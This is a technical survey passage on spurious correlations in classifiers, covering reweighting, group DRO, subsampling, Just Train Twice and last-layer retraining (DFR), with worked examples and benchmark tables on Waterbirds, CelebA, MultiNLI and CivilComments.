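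Their simplest case is a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained with squared error. Each example can move θ only along its own input vector, and its weight affects only how far. So θ equals its starting point plus some linear combination of the training inputs. If those inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such θ fits every label, and any method that brings the training loss to zero must converge to it. Zhai and colleagues checked this with six images of handwritten digits and a 784-parameter model. Standard training, inverse-frequency weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

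For linear classifiers with the logistic loss, they proved that the direction of θ tends to the maximum-margin solution if no example's weight shrinks to zero, the training loss goes to zero, and the direction converges. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) later removed the assumption that the direction converges.

The results for neural networks need stronger assumptions. They cover very wide, fully connected networks, which behave almost like linear models on fixed features. With the logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit and this approximation breaks down, so Zhai and colleagues analyzed only networks with an L2 penalty. They showed that, with the squared error, if the regularized network's training loss ends below ε, its outputs differ from those of unregularized standard training by at most order √ε. A penalty must therefore noticeably worsen the fit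 to the training data before reweighting can make much difference. In the digit experiment, all three methods reached the same solution with a penalty of 0.1, but a penalty of 10 led them to different solutions.

Zhai and colleagues name two main limitations of their result, which requires very wide networks and very long training. Both matter for Waterbirds, where researchers fine-tune a ResNet-50 for a limited time and its features can change. Group DRO gains 17 points there even with every training image fitted, so the title of their paper is too strong as a description of practice.

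### The memorization account

The maximum-margin argument explains why upweighting has no effect on the final solution, but it doesn't explain why that solution would rely on the proxy. In the two-feature example, the maximum-margin head is (1, 0), which ignores the proxy, because any nonzero coefficient on the proxy lowers one of the two margins. For the head to rely on the proxy, something must make the core feature less useful for increasing the margin than it is in this example.

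Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) propose in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that the core feature is noisy, and that the network memorizes the examples its main feature misclassifies, meaning it fits them through details that do not help on other examples. They use an equivalent form of the maximum-margin problem, which is to find the shortest θ that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Memorizing an example makes θ longer, so the shortest solution tends to memorize few examples.

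An example training set has 1,000 points, each labeled +1 or −1. The proxy equals the label on 950 points and has the opposite sign on the other 50. The core feature equals the label on 900 points and has the opposite sign on the other 100. Each point also has a private coordinate, which is 10 for that point and 0 for all others. This coordinate stands for the details that make one photograph unique.

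One candidate solution gives the proxy a coefficient of 1 and the core feature a coefficient of 0. Its margin is 1 on 950 points and −1 on the other 50. For each of those 50 points, a coefficient of 0.2 on the point's private coordinate raises the margin by 0.2 × 10 = 2, to 1, and adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the squared norm of θ. The other candidate gives the core feature a coefficient of 1 and the proxy a coefficient of 0, and it memorizes 100 points.

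| | Proxy | Core feature |
|---|---|---|
| Points to memorize | 50 | 100 |
| Squared norm when every point is fitted | 1 + 50(0.04) = 3 | 1 + 100(0.04) = 5 |
| Error without memorization, unweighted | 5% | 10% |
| Error without memorization, both sides balanced | 50% | 10% |

Changing the example weights leaves the norms at 3 and 5, because every point needs a margin of 1 regardless of its weight. Without the private coordinates, neither candidate can fit every point, so which one has the lower error depends on the weights. With equal weights, it is the proxy. If the 50 points that contradict the proxy are given the same total weight as the other 950, the proxy's error rises to 50%. The core feature's error stays at 10%, assuming its mistakes are equally common in both groups.

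This comparison covers only two candidate solutions. The exact optimum, which is the shortest θ, uses both features. Under the same assumption, its coefficients are about 0.60 on the proxy and 0.34 on the core feature, and its squared norm is about 1.9. On new points, whose details match none of the private coordinates, the proxy outweighs the core feature whenever the two disagree, so this θ makes the same predictions as the proxy alone.

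Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues proved a general version for a linear model with one core feature and one proxy. With enough noise features added, the worst-group error is at least two thirds, with or without reweighting. With no noise features, reweighting can keep it below one quarter. The proof assumes that at most one training point in 2,001 contradicts the proxy, a far more extreme imbalance than in Waterbirds, where 5% do.

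There is some evidence of memorization in real networks. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces it to a small share of neurons, which fit the minority examples in training but do not help on new ones. It is less clear that the core feature is noisier than the proxy. In the test with plain grey backgrounds, a network predicted the label from the bird about as reliably as the Waterbirds backgrounds predict it. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues acknowledge that the core feature might instead be accurate but more complex, which could also lead a network to rely on the proxy.

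### Experiments on model size

If memorization is the problem, reweighting should work better in models too small to memorize. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this by training models of different sizes with the minority groups upweighted. For CelebA, they varied the width of a small image network from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed fixed features from a pretrained network through 1 to 10,000 random projections and fitted a linear classifier to the result.

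| Dataset | Best small model | Worst-group accuracy, best small model | Worst-group accuracy, models that fit every example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Width 1 | 74.4% | below 40% for the largest |
| Waterbirds | 90 projections | 73.4% | 57.6% at best |

Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets. Without reweighting, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size, so small models needed the weights too.

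Simulations with 3,000 artificial points helped isolate the cause. Larger models did worse on the minority groups only when the majority was large and the proxy was informative enough compared with the core feature. When the researchers replaced the proxy with noise, or made the groups equal in size, the largest models had the best worst-group accuracy. These results support the memorization account more directly than the image experiments do, because real groups can differ in other ways, such as the number of wrong labels.

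### Is strong regularization necessary?

A strong penalty keeps the model from fitting every training example, so the example weights matter again. In experiments by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, raising the L2 penalty to 0.1 greatly improved the worst-group accuracy of large reweighted models, though a small model still did best on CelebA. Early stopping also prevents a close fit, and the method in the next section relies on it. But Zhai and colleagues point to benchmark studies in which reweighting did not significantly improve on standard training even with early stopping.

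Subsampling avoids the need for strong regularization by discarding examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. In the 1,000-point example, it keeps all 50 points that contradict the proxy and 50 of the others. The proxy solution still memorizes 50 points and has a squared norm of 3. The core solution memorizes only 10 and has a squared norm of 1 + 10(0.04) = 1.4, so it now has the smaller norm. The exact optimum on these 100 points gives the proxy no weight. Reweighting cannot do this because it keeps every majority point, and each one still has to be fitted.

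Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained a large network on only 3.4% of the CelebA training data. It reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy, about 10 points higher than their best reweighted model, and its average accuracy was also slightly higher. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) supports this result with a proof that balancing groups by discarding data lowers the worst-group error of the maximum-margin classifier when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

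Idrissi and colleagues also applied their test of weak regularization, without early stopping, to reweighting and subsampling. Subtracting the drops they report from each method's best result gives these averages for worst-group accuracy:

| Method | Any regularization | Weak regularization |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.5% | 64.1% |
| Reweighting groups | 78.4% | 66.4% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 70.2% |
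| Subsampling groups | 78.8% | 77.3% |

Group subsampling lost only 1.5 points, while group reweighting lost 12. Reweighting still led standard training by 2.3 points, down from 4.9. The chosen settings show the same dependence. On Waterbirds, the best reweighted model used the largest available penalty and stopped after 3 passes through the data. The best subsampled model used a penalty 100 times smaller and ran for about 175 passes, although each pass covered only 224 images.

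Discarding data does not by itself prevent a drop in accuracy under weak regularization. When Idrissi and colleagues balanced the classes instead of the groups, weak regularization lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.5 points with subsampling and 6.5 points with reweighting. Strong regularization is therefore important for getting the full benefit of group weights with the usual loss, but not for high worst-group accuracy in general.

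### Losses whose weights survive interpolation

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues kept the weights and changed the loss. They blame the exponential tail of the logistic loss for the failure of reweighting, and replace it with a tail that falls more slowly. For margins z above a threshold β, their loss is

ℓ(z) = 1 / (z − (β − 1))^α

where α > 0 sets how fast the loss falls. With α = 1 and a large margin m, an example of weight k pulls on θ with a force of about k/m². An example with 62 times the weight of another therefore exerts the same pull when its margin is √62, or about 7.9, times as large. With the logistic loss, its margin would only have to be 4.1 units larger. A fixed difference becomes negligible as θ grows, but a fixed ratio does not, so the weights continue to affect the direction even in the limit. For linearly separable data, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues proved that gradient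 descent tends to the direction that minimizes

Σ_i w_i / (y_i(θ·x_i))^α over θ with ‖θ‖ = 1 and every margin positive

where w_i is the weight of example i.

They also analyzed a linear problem in which the common class is τ times as large as the rare one. The usual choice is to give the rare class a weight of τ, but their proof for α = 1 uses weights near τ³, which keep the two classes' influence on training roughly equal. In a suitable setting, the test error then tends to zero, while the maximum-margin classifier's error is at least 12.5%.

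The new loss was tested on deep networks trained without regularization beyond the point where they reached 100% training accuracy. One dataset was a 2% sample of CelebA with only 33 images in the smallest group, and the other had ten times as many cats as dogs. With weights, the new loss beat the standard one on both datasets, by up to 9 points of test accuracy. Making the weights more extreme improved the new loss's results further but hardly changed those of the standard loss. These are average accuracies on balanced test sets, so they do not directly measure accuracy on the worst group.

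Other researchers have scaled the scores of each class or group differently in the loss, which forces larger margins on the rare ones. The most general version, the vector-scaling loss, did about as well on CelebA as the new loss from Wang, Chatterji and colleagues. When they combined each loss with group DRO, the new loss had 8 points higher worst-group accuracy. Such comparisons depend on tuning. On the cats and dogs, the vector-scaling loss scored 58.6% with its published range of settings. A wider search added about 10 points and put it 2 points ahead of the new loss. Subsampling with the ordinary loss was also a strong baseline, so a new loss is not always worth the effort.

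### Balancing and scale in pretrained networks

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of balancing classes: discarding examples from the larger class, sampling the smaller class more often, and giving the smaller class more weight in the loss. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained networks without early stopping and balanced only the classes, which requires no group labels for training. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training with both extra sampling and extra weight, and ended no better than without balancing. The researchers attribute this to overfitting on the minority group within the smaller class, such as the blond men in CelebA.

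Discarding examples worked best on CelebA, where it keeps all the blond men. On Waterbirds, discarding hurt performance because cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds also cuts the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues therefore tried discarding only part of the larger class and then sampling the two classes equally, which gave the best results on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%). *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that extra sampling and extra weight can also cause a collapse when researchers balance groups instead of classes. On Waterbirds, discarding images until the groups were equal worked well.

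LaBonte, Hill and colleagues also tested networks with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. With suitable class balancing, larger networks generally had better worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds and CelebA, this accuracy kept improving well past the size at which the networks fitted every training example. On CivilComments, it fell slightly after that point. With unsuitable balancing or none, larger networks did no better or did worse.

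Different set-ups may explain why the gains on Waterbirds and CelebA seem to contradict the earlier model-size experiments. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on CelebA and fitted only a linear classifier to fixed features on Waterbirds, whereas LaBonte, Hill and colleagues fine-tuned whole pretrained networks. A larger pretrained network may represent the core feature with less noise. Even without reweighting, if the core feature in the 1,000-point example contradicted the label on 20 points instead of 100, the core solution would have a squared norm of 1 + 20(0.04) = 1.8, compared with 3 for the proxy.

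## Upweighting the examples a first model gets wrong

Group DRO and group reweighting both need a group label for every training example. Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) introduced in a paper of the same name, uses the mistakes of a first model instead. If that model relies mainly on the background, it will tend to mislabel birds on the unusual background, and these are the images that need more weight. The method has four steps:

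1. Train a first model with standard training, but stop after T passes through the data.
2. Collect every training example that this model misclassifies. These examples form the error set.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in the error set λ times and every other example once. This has much the same effect as multiplying the losses on the error set by λ.
4. Train a second model on the new set, starting again from the original pretrained weights.

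The first model must not fit every training example, because the error set would then be empty and the second round would repeat standard training. Early stopping and a strong L2 penalty prevent this, and they leave the highest error rates in the smallest groups, as the group DRO experiments showed. Those errors were a defect in a finished model, but here they help to locate the minority examples. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues used an L2 penalty of 1, stopped the first model after 60 passes and set λ to 100. The second model had the same penalty, which kept it from fitting every example and cancelling the effect of the weights.

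### Results on the four benchmarks

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The last column shows how much of the gap between standard training and group DRO JTT closed.

| Dataset | Standard | JTT | Group DRO | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 | 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 | 48% |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 95% |

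Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points on CivilComments, about 4 on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, and 7.6 on CelebA.

Idrissi and colleagues tested a simpler method that gives the rarer class more weight and, like JTT, requires no group labels for training. Its worst-group accuracy was 2.1 points higher than JTT's on average, and it ran almost twice as fast. It is therefore unclear whether JTT finds the minority groups or mostly balances the classes.

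### What the error set contains

Two numbers describe how well an error set stands in for group labels. Precision is the share of the error set that belongs to the minority, and recall is the share of the minority that the error set contains. On Waterbirds, the error set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, or 49 of the 56. They made up 19.1% of the set, 16 times their share of the training data. Together with the figures that Liu and colleagues give for the other groups, this implies roughly the following counts:

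| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share of new training set (λ = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird, land | 3,498 | 4 | 13% |
| Landbird, water | 184 | 68 | 23% |
| Waterbird, land | 56 | 49 | 16% |
| Waterbird, water | 1,057 | 136 | 48% |

The set has about 257 images, of which 117 belong to the two minority groups. Precision is 117/257, or 46%, and recall is 117/240, or 49%. A random set would have a precision of only 5%. Upweighting even this imperfect selection makes the background a much less useful proxy for the label. The two agree in 95% of the original training images, but in only 61% of the upweighted set. With a smaller λ of 6, which Liu and colleagues chose for the two text datasets, the background would still agree with the label in 86% of cases.

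More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, where the background predicts the right label. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first model gets them wrong because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing these images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group made little difference (86.0%), so the result depends mainly on how many images come from each group. They also used the true group labels to upweight only the examples that conflict with the proxy. Worst-group accuracy was then just 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below JTT's.

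Class balance seems to matter even more on other datasets. In CelebA, blond men were 10 times as common in the error set as in the training data, but about three quarters of the error set were blond women, who fit the proxy. In CivilComments, the reported figures imply that the first model misclassified about 96% of the toxic comments that mention an identity and at most 1% of the non-toxic ones, so the error set almost matched the "toxic" class. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the labels does about as well as group DRO here.

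### The choice of stopping time

On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues trained the first model for between 20 and 100 passes. Worst-group accuracy was high when they stopped after 40 to 60 passes and lower when they stopped earlier or later. They also tried updating the error set while the second model trained. Updating it every 50 passes gave 88.6%, slightly better than the fixed set, but updating it every 10 passes gave only 77.1%. This may explain why a related method, which upweights the examples with the highest current loss at every step, reached only 75.9%.

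Kumar trains the first model to convergence, which avoids having to choose a stopping time, then blurs each training image and flags it if the predicted class changes. The idea is that a network relies on fragile details to fit minority images, and blurring destroys those details. The method flagged 462 Waterbirds images, 169 of them from the minority groups, for a precision of 37% and a recall of 70%. Rebalancing with these flags raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using the true group labels. Kumar tested the method on one dataset with a single training run.

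### Does the network learn the proxy first?

JTT relies on a briefly trained model having learned the proxy but not yet the core feature. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) had studied this assumption a year earlier in *Learning from Failure*, and found that the proxy in their experiments was harmful only when it was easier to learn than the intended feature. They colored handwritten digits so that 99% of the images of each digit had the same color. A network trained to recognize the digits was right only 50.3% of the time when digit and color were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for one trained on unbiased data. When the task was to recognize the color and the digit was the proxy, the same correlation barely reduced accuracy (99.97%, compared with 100%).

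The training losses followed the same pattern. When the proxy was the easier feature, the loss on examples that fit it soon fell to almost zero, while the loss on conflicting examples rose before it fell. When the proxy was the harder feature, the two loss curves were almost identical. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) supports this with a proof that, early in training, the proxy almost completely determines a two-layer network's output for most of the class if the majority group is large enough and its proxy is less noisy than the core feature.

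Nam and colleagues' own method, also called Learning from Failure, trains two networks side by side. The first uses a loss that keeps it biased:

(1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies each example's gradient by p^q. With q = 0.5, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 95% of its usual influence, while one with p = 0.1 keeps only 32%. The network therefore concentrates on what it already finds easy. The second network weights each example by

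ℓ₁ / (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the usual losses of the first and second networks. An example with losses of 3 and 1 gets a weight of 0.75, and one with losses of 0.1 and 0.9 gets 0.1.

Learning from Failure raised accuracy on the colored digits from 50.3% to 74.0%. When the first model used the ordinary loss, accuracy stayed at 49.9%, so this method also depends on keeping the first model from learning too much. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, its worst-group accuracy was 2 to 11 points lower than JTT's on all four benchmarks.

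### Mislabeled examples

If a training example is mislabeled, a model that has learned the right rule will appear to get it wrong, so JTT gives the wrong label more weight. Oh et al. (2022) tested this in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* by flipping a share of the training labels at random. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
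|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 68.7 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 62.9 |
| | JTT | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| CelebA | Standard | 48.7 | 47.7 | 48.0 | 48.5 |
| | JTT | 82.2 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 15.1 |

With 20% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, JTT's average accuracy was only 13.5%, far worse than guessing. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. About 700 of the 3,498 landbirds on land are labeled "waterbird". If the first model classifies them as landbirds, they all enter the error set, and with λ = 100 their wrong labels have about 25 times the total weight of the other 2,798 landbirds' correct labels. The second model then learns to classify landbirds as waterbirds.

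Wrong labels do less damage when the first model predicts them. In CMNIST, another dataset of colored digits, 25% of the labels are wrong by design, yet *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* reports 67.3% worst-group accuracy for JTT, compared with 3.4% for standard training and 73.1% for group DRO. A likely reason is that the colors in this dataset usually match the wrong labels, so a first model that relies on color predicts most of those labels, which keeps the mislabeled examples out of the error set.

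Other ways of choosing examples are more robust to label noise. Oh and colleagues upweight the examples that a specially trained first model is most uncertain about, and their method still reaches 81.8% on Waterbirds with 30% of the labels flipped. The optimal transport method uses no first model. It upweights training examples that resemble minority examples from a correctly labeled validation set, and reaches 85.3% at the same noise level.

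### Hard examples and hard proxies

Some examples are hard for reasons unrelated to the proxy. On MultiNLI, the reported precision and recall imply that the error set contained roughly 30% of the training pairs. Neutral pairs with a negation word, the group with the lowest accuracy under standard training, made up 2.2% of the error set, about twice their share of the data. Most of the upweighted pairs contained no negation, which may be why JTT gained least on this dataset.

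Difficulty also varies within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyzes a simplified model in which, early in training, the margins of some minority examples speed up while others slow down, depending on how strongly each example shows the core feature and the proxy. Using a single stopping time for the first model may therefore identify some members of a minority group and miss others.

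When there is no clear proxy, upweighting errors may not help. In *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023), JTT did worse than standard training on satellite images from new years (31.8% against 32.4% in the worst region) and on tissue slides from new hospitals (66.3% against 70.6% on average). Group DRO also did worse than standard training on both, so the problem isn't specific to upweighting errors.

The assumption fails most directly when the proxy is about as hard to learn as the core feature. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built such cases in *Complexity Matters*. In one, each image combined two photographs. The label was whether the first showed a cat or a dog. The proxy was whether the second showed a truck or a car, and it agreed with the label 95% of the time. The network learned both features at the same time, so its errors never clearly separated the minority from the rest.

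Qiu and colleagues measured the match with the Jaccard score, which is the number of examples two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. The score stayed below 0.5 throughout training. A low score doesn't by itself rule out success, since the Waterbirds counts above give only about 0.31. But upweighting didn't help here either. Even with the best error set from any stopping time, worst-group accuracy was 53%, which is close to chance and no better than before.

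### How far JTT avoids group labels

JTT uses no group labels for training, but Liu and colleagues chose T, λ and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose them by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both lower figures are below the standard training results in the table, although they tuned that baseline with group labels too.

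The validation set can be small. On Waterbirds, 119 labeled images were enough to reach 86.9%, though half as many gave only 76.0%. On CelebA, 993 faces were enough. JTT greatly reduces the amount of labeling needed, but someone must still know what the proxy is and find examples that conflict with it.

### What the second model's success shows

The second model trains on the same images and labels as the first, but in different proportions. When it does better on the minority groups, the training data and pretrained weights together must have contained enough information for the model to rely less on the proxy. The pretrained weights may contribute much of this information, since Qiu and colleagues note that networks trained on Waterbirds from random weights fail to learn the core feature entirely.

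This success doesn't show that the first model already represented the core feature. In the two-feature example, suppose one first model's representation contains only the proxy s, while another's contains both c and s, with last-layer weights of (1, 2). Both produce the same error set, the cases in which the proxy and the label disagree. The model trained in the second round starts again from the pretrained weights and uses only the error set from the first round, so it turns out the same in either case. It may therefore have learned a core feature that the first model lacked. To test what the first model had learned, researchers have to keep its features fixed and change only how the last layer weights them.

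## Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps a trained network's features fixed and fits a new last layer to data in which the proxy no longer predicts the label. In the two-feature example, it would replace the weights (1, 2) with something close to (1, 0) and leave c and s as they are. The method has five steps:

1. Train the whole network with standard training, without group labels, reweighting or early stopping.
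2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest. Run the frozen network once on each example in a second dataset, usually the validation set, and store the representations.
3. Balance the groups. Keep every example from the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others.
4. Rescale each number in the representation to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then fit a new last layer by regularized logistic regression.
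5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random samples, and average the ten sets of weights.

With two classes, step 4 amounts to

minimize over w and b: Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where zᵢ is the representation of example i, yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1), w holds the new weights and b is a constant offset. The last term is an L1 penalty. It pulls every weight toward zero with the same force, however small the weight already is, so many weights end up at exactly zero. This matters because a balanced set from the Waterbirds validation data has only 532 images (133 per group), while the representation has 2,048 numbers. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

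Kirichenko and colleagues tune only the penalty strength λ. They fit the last layer on half of the validation set, choose the λ that gives the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, then refit on the whole set.

Averaging in step 5 lets the method use more of the data. Each Waterbirds sample contains all 266 waterbirds but only 266 of the 933 landbirds, and ten samples together cover almost all the landbirds. Since a score is linear in the weights, averaging the weights of the ten heads gives the same result as averaging their scores. On CelebA, a single fit reached about 85% worst-group accuracy, and an average of three fits reached 88.6%.

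### Accuracy, labels and cost

Each cell gives worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy second, in percent, as Kirichenko and colleagues report them.

| Dataset | Standard training | JTT | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 86.7 / 93.3 | 91.4 / 93.5 | 92.9 / 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 81.1 / 88.0 | 88.9 / 92.9 | 88.3 / 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 72.6 / 78.6 | 77.7 / 81.4 | 74.7 / 82.1 |
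| CivilComments | 55.6 / 92.1 | 69.3 / 91.1 | 69.9 / 88.9 | 70.1 / 87.2 |

DFR has higher worst-group accuracy than JTT on all four datasets. It is about level with group DRO on three and trails it by 3 points on the fourth, MultiNLI. The worst-group figures for JTT and group DRO match those Liu and colleagues already published, so differences of about a point mean little.

DFR needs group labels only for the validation set, but that still means 1,199 labels for Waterbirds, 19,867 for CelebA, 45,180 for CivilComments and 82,462 for MultiNLI. These validation sets are 12% to 40% as large as the training sets. JTT uses the same validation labels, but only to choose its settings.

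The comparison also favors DFR on Waterbirds because the validation set there contains 599 images in which the background conflicts with the bird, while the training set contains only 240. To see how accurate a network could be without the training set, Kirichenko and colleagues took one pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned all of it on the balanced validation set. Its worst-group accuracy was 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, about 4 points lower than DFR's on each.

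Both pretraining and step 1, training on the benchmark, contribute to the features. DFR reached 88.7% on Waterbirds but 73.1% on CelebA when it used ImageNet features and skipped step 1. It reached 53.9% on Waterbirds and 85.0% on CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images, when it used step 1 without pretraining.

DFR is much less sensitive than standard training to the settings used in step 1. Over eight combinations of settings on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% for the original networks and from 88.0% to 93.1% for DFR. The network at 24.1% rose to 88.0% with a new last layer. Retraining more of the network on the balanced validation data didn't help. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% for the last layer alone, 87.2% for the last two layers, 83.0% for the last block of layers and 77.8% for the whole network from scratch.

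Retraining the last layer adds little computation because the frozen network processes each example only once. Refitting the last layer on 1.2 million stored representations takes minutes on a single graphics processor. One run of group DRO takes little more computation than standard training, but every new combination of settings requires retraining the whole network, whereas DFR can reuse the same stored representations for every value of λ.

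### Why held-out data works better

Step 2 could use the training set instead of the validation set, which would require no extra data. The table compares the two choices by worst-group accuracy, in percent. For the third row, Kirichenko and colleagues trained the feature extractor without the minority groups, then refit the last layer on balanced training data.

| Data for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
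|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refitting | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Training data | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| Training data, minority groups new to the feature extractor | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 66.5 |
| Validation data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

Refitting on data the feature extractor was trained on gives the lowest accuracy of the three on every dataset except Waterbirds, where it is level with the third row. This is probably because the feature extractor has already fitted the minority training examples, partly through details that new minority examples don't share, so the two sets have different representations. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the representations for Waterbirds and found this difference between the training and test images of the minority groups. It disappeared when the feature extractor had not been trained on the minority images.

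A third number in the two-feature example shows how the shift misleads the new head. Suppose the core feature is weak, so that the representation holds 0.5y, the proxy s, and a memory feature m. For minority images the extractor was trained on, m is 4y. For all other images, m is 0. Consider the head with the smallest L1 penalty that gives every image a margin of at least 1:

- On the training images, it is (0, 1, 0.5). The proxy handles the majority, and memory corrects the minority (−1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1). On a new minority image, m is 0 and the margin is −1, so the answer is wrong.
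- On held-out images, m is always 0 and cannot correct anything. The head has to be (2, 0, 0), which uses only the core feature and is right on new images from every group.

Balancing the groups doesn't remove this problem, because the first head already fits every training image in every group.

Later comparisons with DFR depend on which version is used. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* lists DFR at 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA, the figures for the version refitted on training data. The paper's method beats that version by 10 points on CelebA, but it beats the standard version by only about 2 points.

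### Waterbirds without backgrounds

Kirichenko and colleagues developed DFR after finding that networks with poor worst-group accuracy did well on images with the background removed. The result for the usual 95% mixture appeared earlier, and they repeated the test with other training sets. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on plain grey |
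|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on plain grey | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Even the network that never saw a mismatched background correctly classified 94.0% of the birds in its worst group against a grey background. The strength of the correlation strongly affected how much the background interfered, but barely affected how well the network recognized a bird alone. Pretraining on ImageNet may again explain much of that ability.

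The network in the last row was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned that water goes with waterbirds, yet it did about as badly on ordinary images as the network trained on the 95% mixture. Unfamiliar backgrounds can evidently lower accuracy even when a network has not learned this correlation, so low worst-group accuracy may not mean, as is usually assumed, that the network learned it.

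Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the proxy. With a 95% match between bird and background, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary images and 93.1% on backgrounds without birds. The network relied on the bird when the bird was the proxy, which suggests that reliance on backgrounds in Waterbirds does not come only from a general bias toward scenery.

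### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

Waterbirds is artificial, so Kirichenko and colleagues also applied DFR to networks trained on ImageNet. To study backgrounds, they used ImageNet-9, which groups some ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, and a version of it that places each object on the background of another, randomly chosen image. A last layer fitted to the original photographs correctly classified 92% of objects on black backgrounds but only 86% on random backgrounds.

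Refitting the last layer on the random-background images improved accuracy on unusual backgrounds, including paintings. The researchers replaced the background of each test image in seven ways and measured how often the predicted class stayed the same. Refitting raised this share from 87.5% to 92.4%, or to 93.1% when it used a mixture of original and random-background images. With the mixture, accuracy fell only slightly on the original photographs, where the background is a useful clue.

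Reliance on texture proved harder to correct. When an image combines one object's shape with another's texture, ImageNet networks mostly follow the texture, while people mostly follow the shape. The shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape. To raise it, the researchers used Stylized ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which an image-processing method has replaced the original textures.

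| What was trained | Training images | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| Whole network | Stylized | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| Whole network | Both | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| Last layer only | Stylized | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Last layer only | Both | 30.6% | 74.5% |

Retraining the last layer on stylized images increased shape bias only about a fifth as much as training the whole network did, and it lowered ordinary accuracy by 11 points. The features of an ImageNet network evidently contain some shape information, but reweighting them works much less well than learning better ones.

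### Earlier work on refitting the classifier

DFR combines ideas that others had tried separately. Kirichenko and colleagues discuss three precedents. The first is the work of Kang and colleagues (2019) on long-tailed datasets, in which a few classes have most of the examples. They trained a network normally, then corrected its last layer on the same training data, sampling every class equally often. One of their methods refits all the weights of the last layer. The other only multiplies each class's weights by a learned constant. This cannot correct the balance between features within a class. In the two-feature example, it would only turn the weights (1, 2) into a multiple of (1, 2).

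The worst-group accuracies below, in percent, show what happened when Kirichenko and colleagues adapted these methods step by step.

| Method | Data | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant per class | Training | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| New last layer, classes sampled equally | Training | 74.5 | 52.9 |
| New last layer, groups sampled equally | Training | 76.5 | 56.1 |
| New last layer, groups sampled equally | Validation | 89.2 | 67.7 |
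| DFR | Training | 90.2 | 80.7 |
| DFR | Validation | 92.9 | 88.3 |

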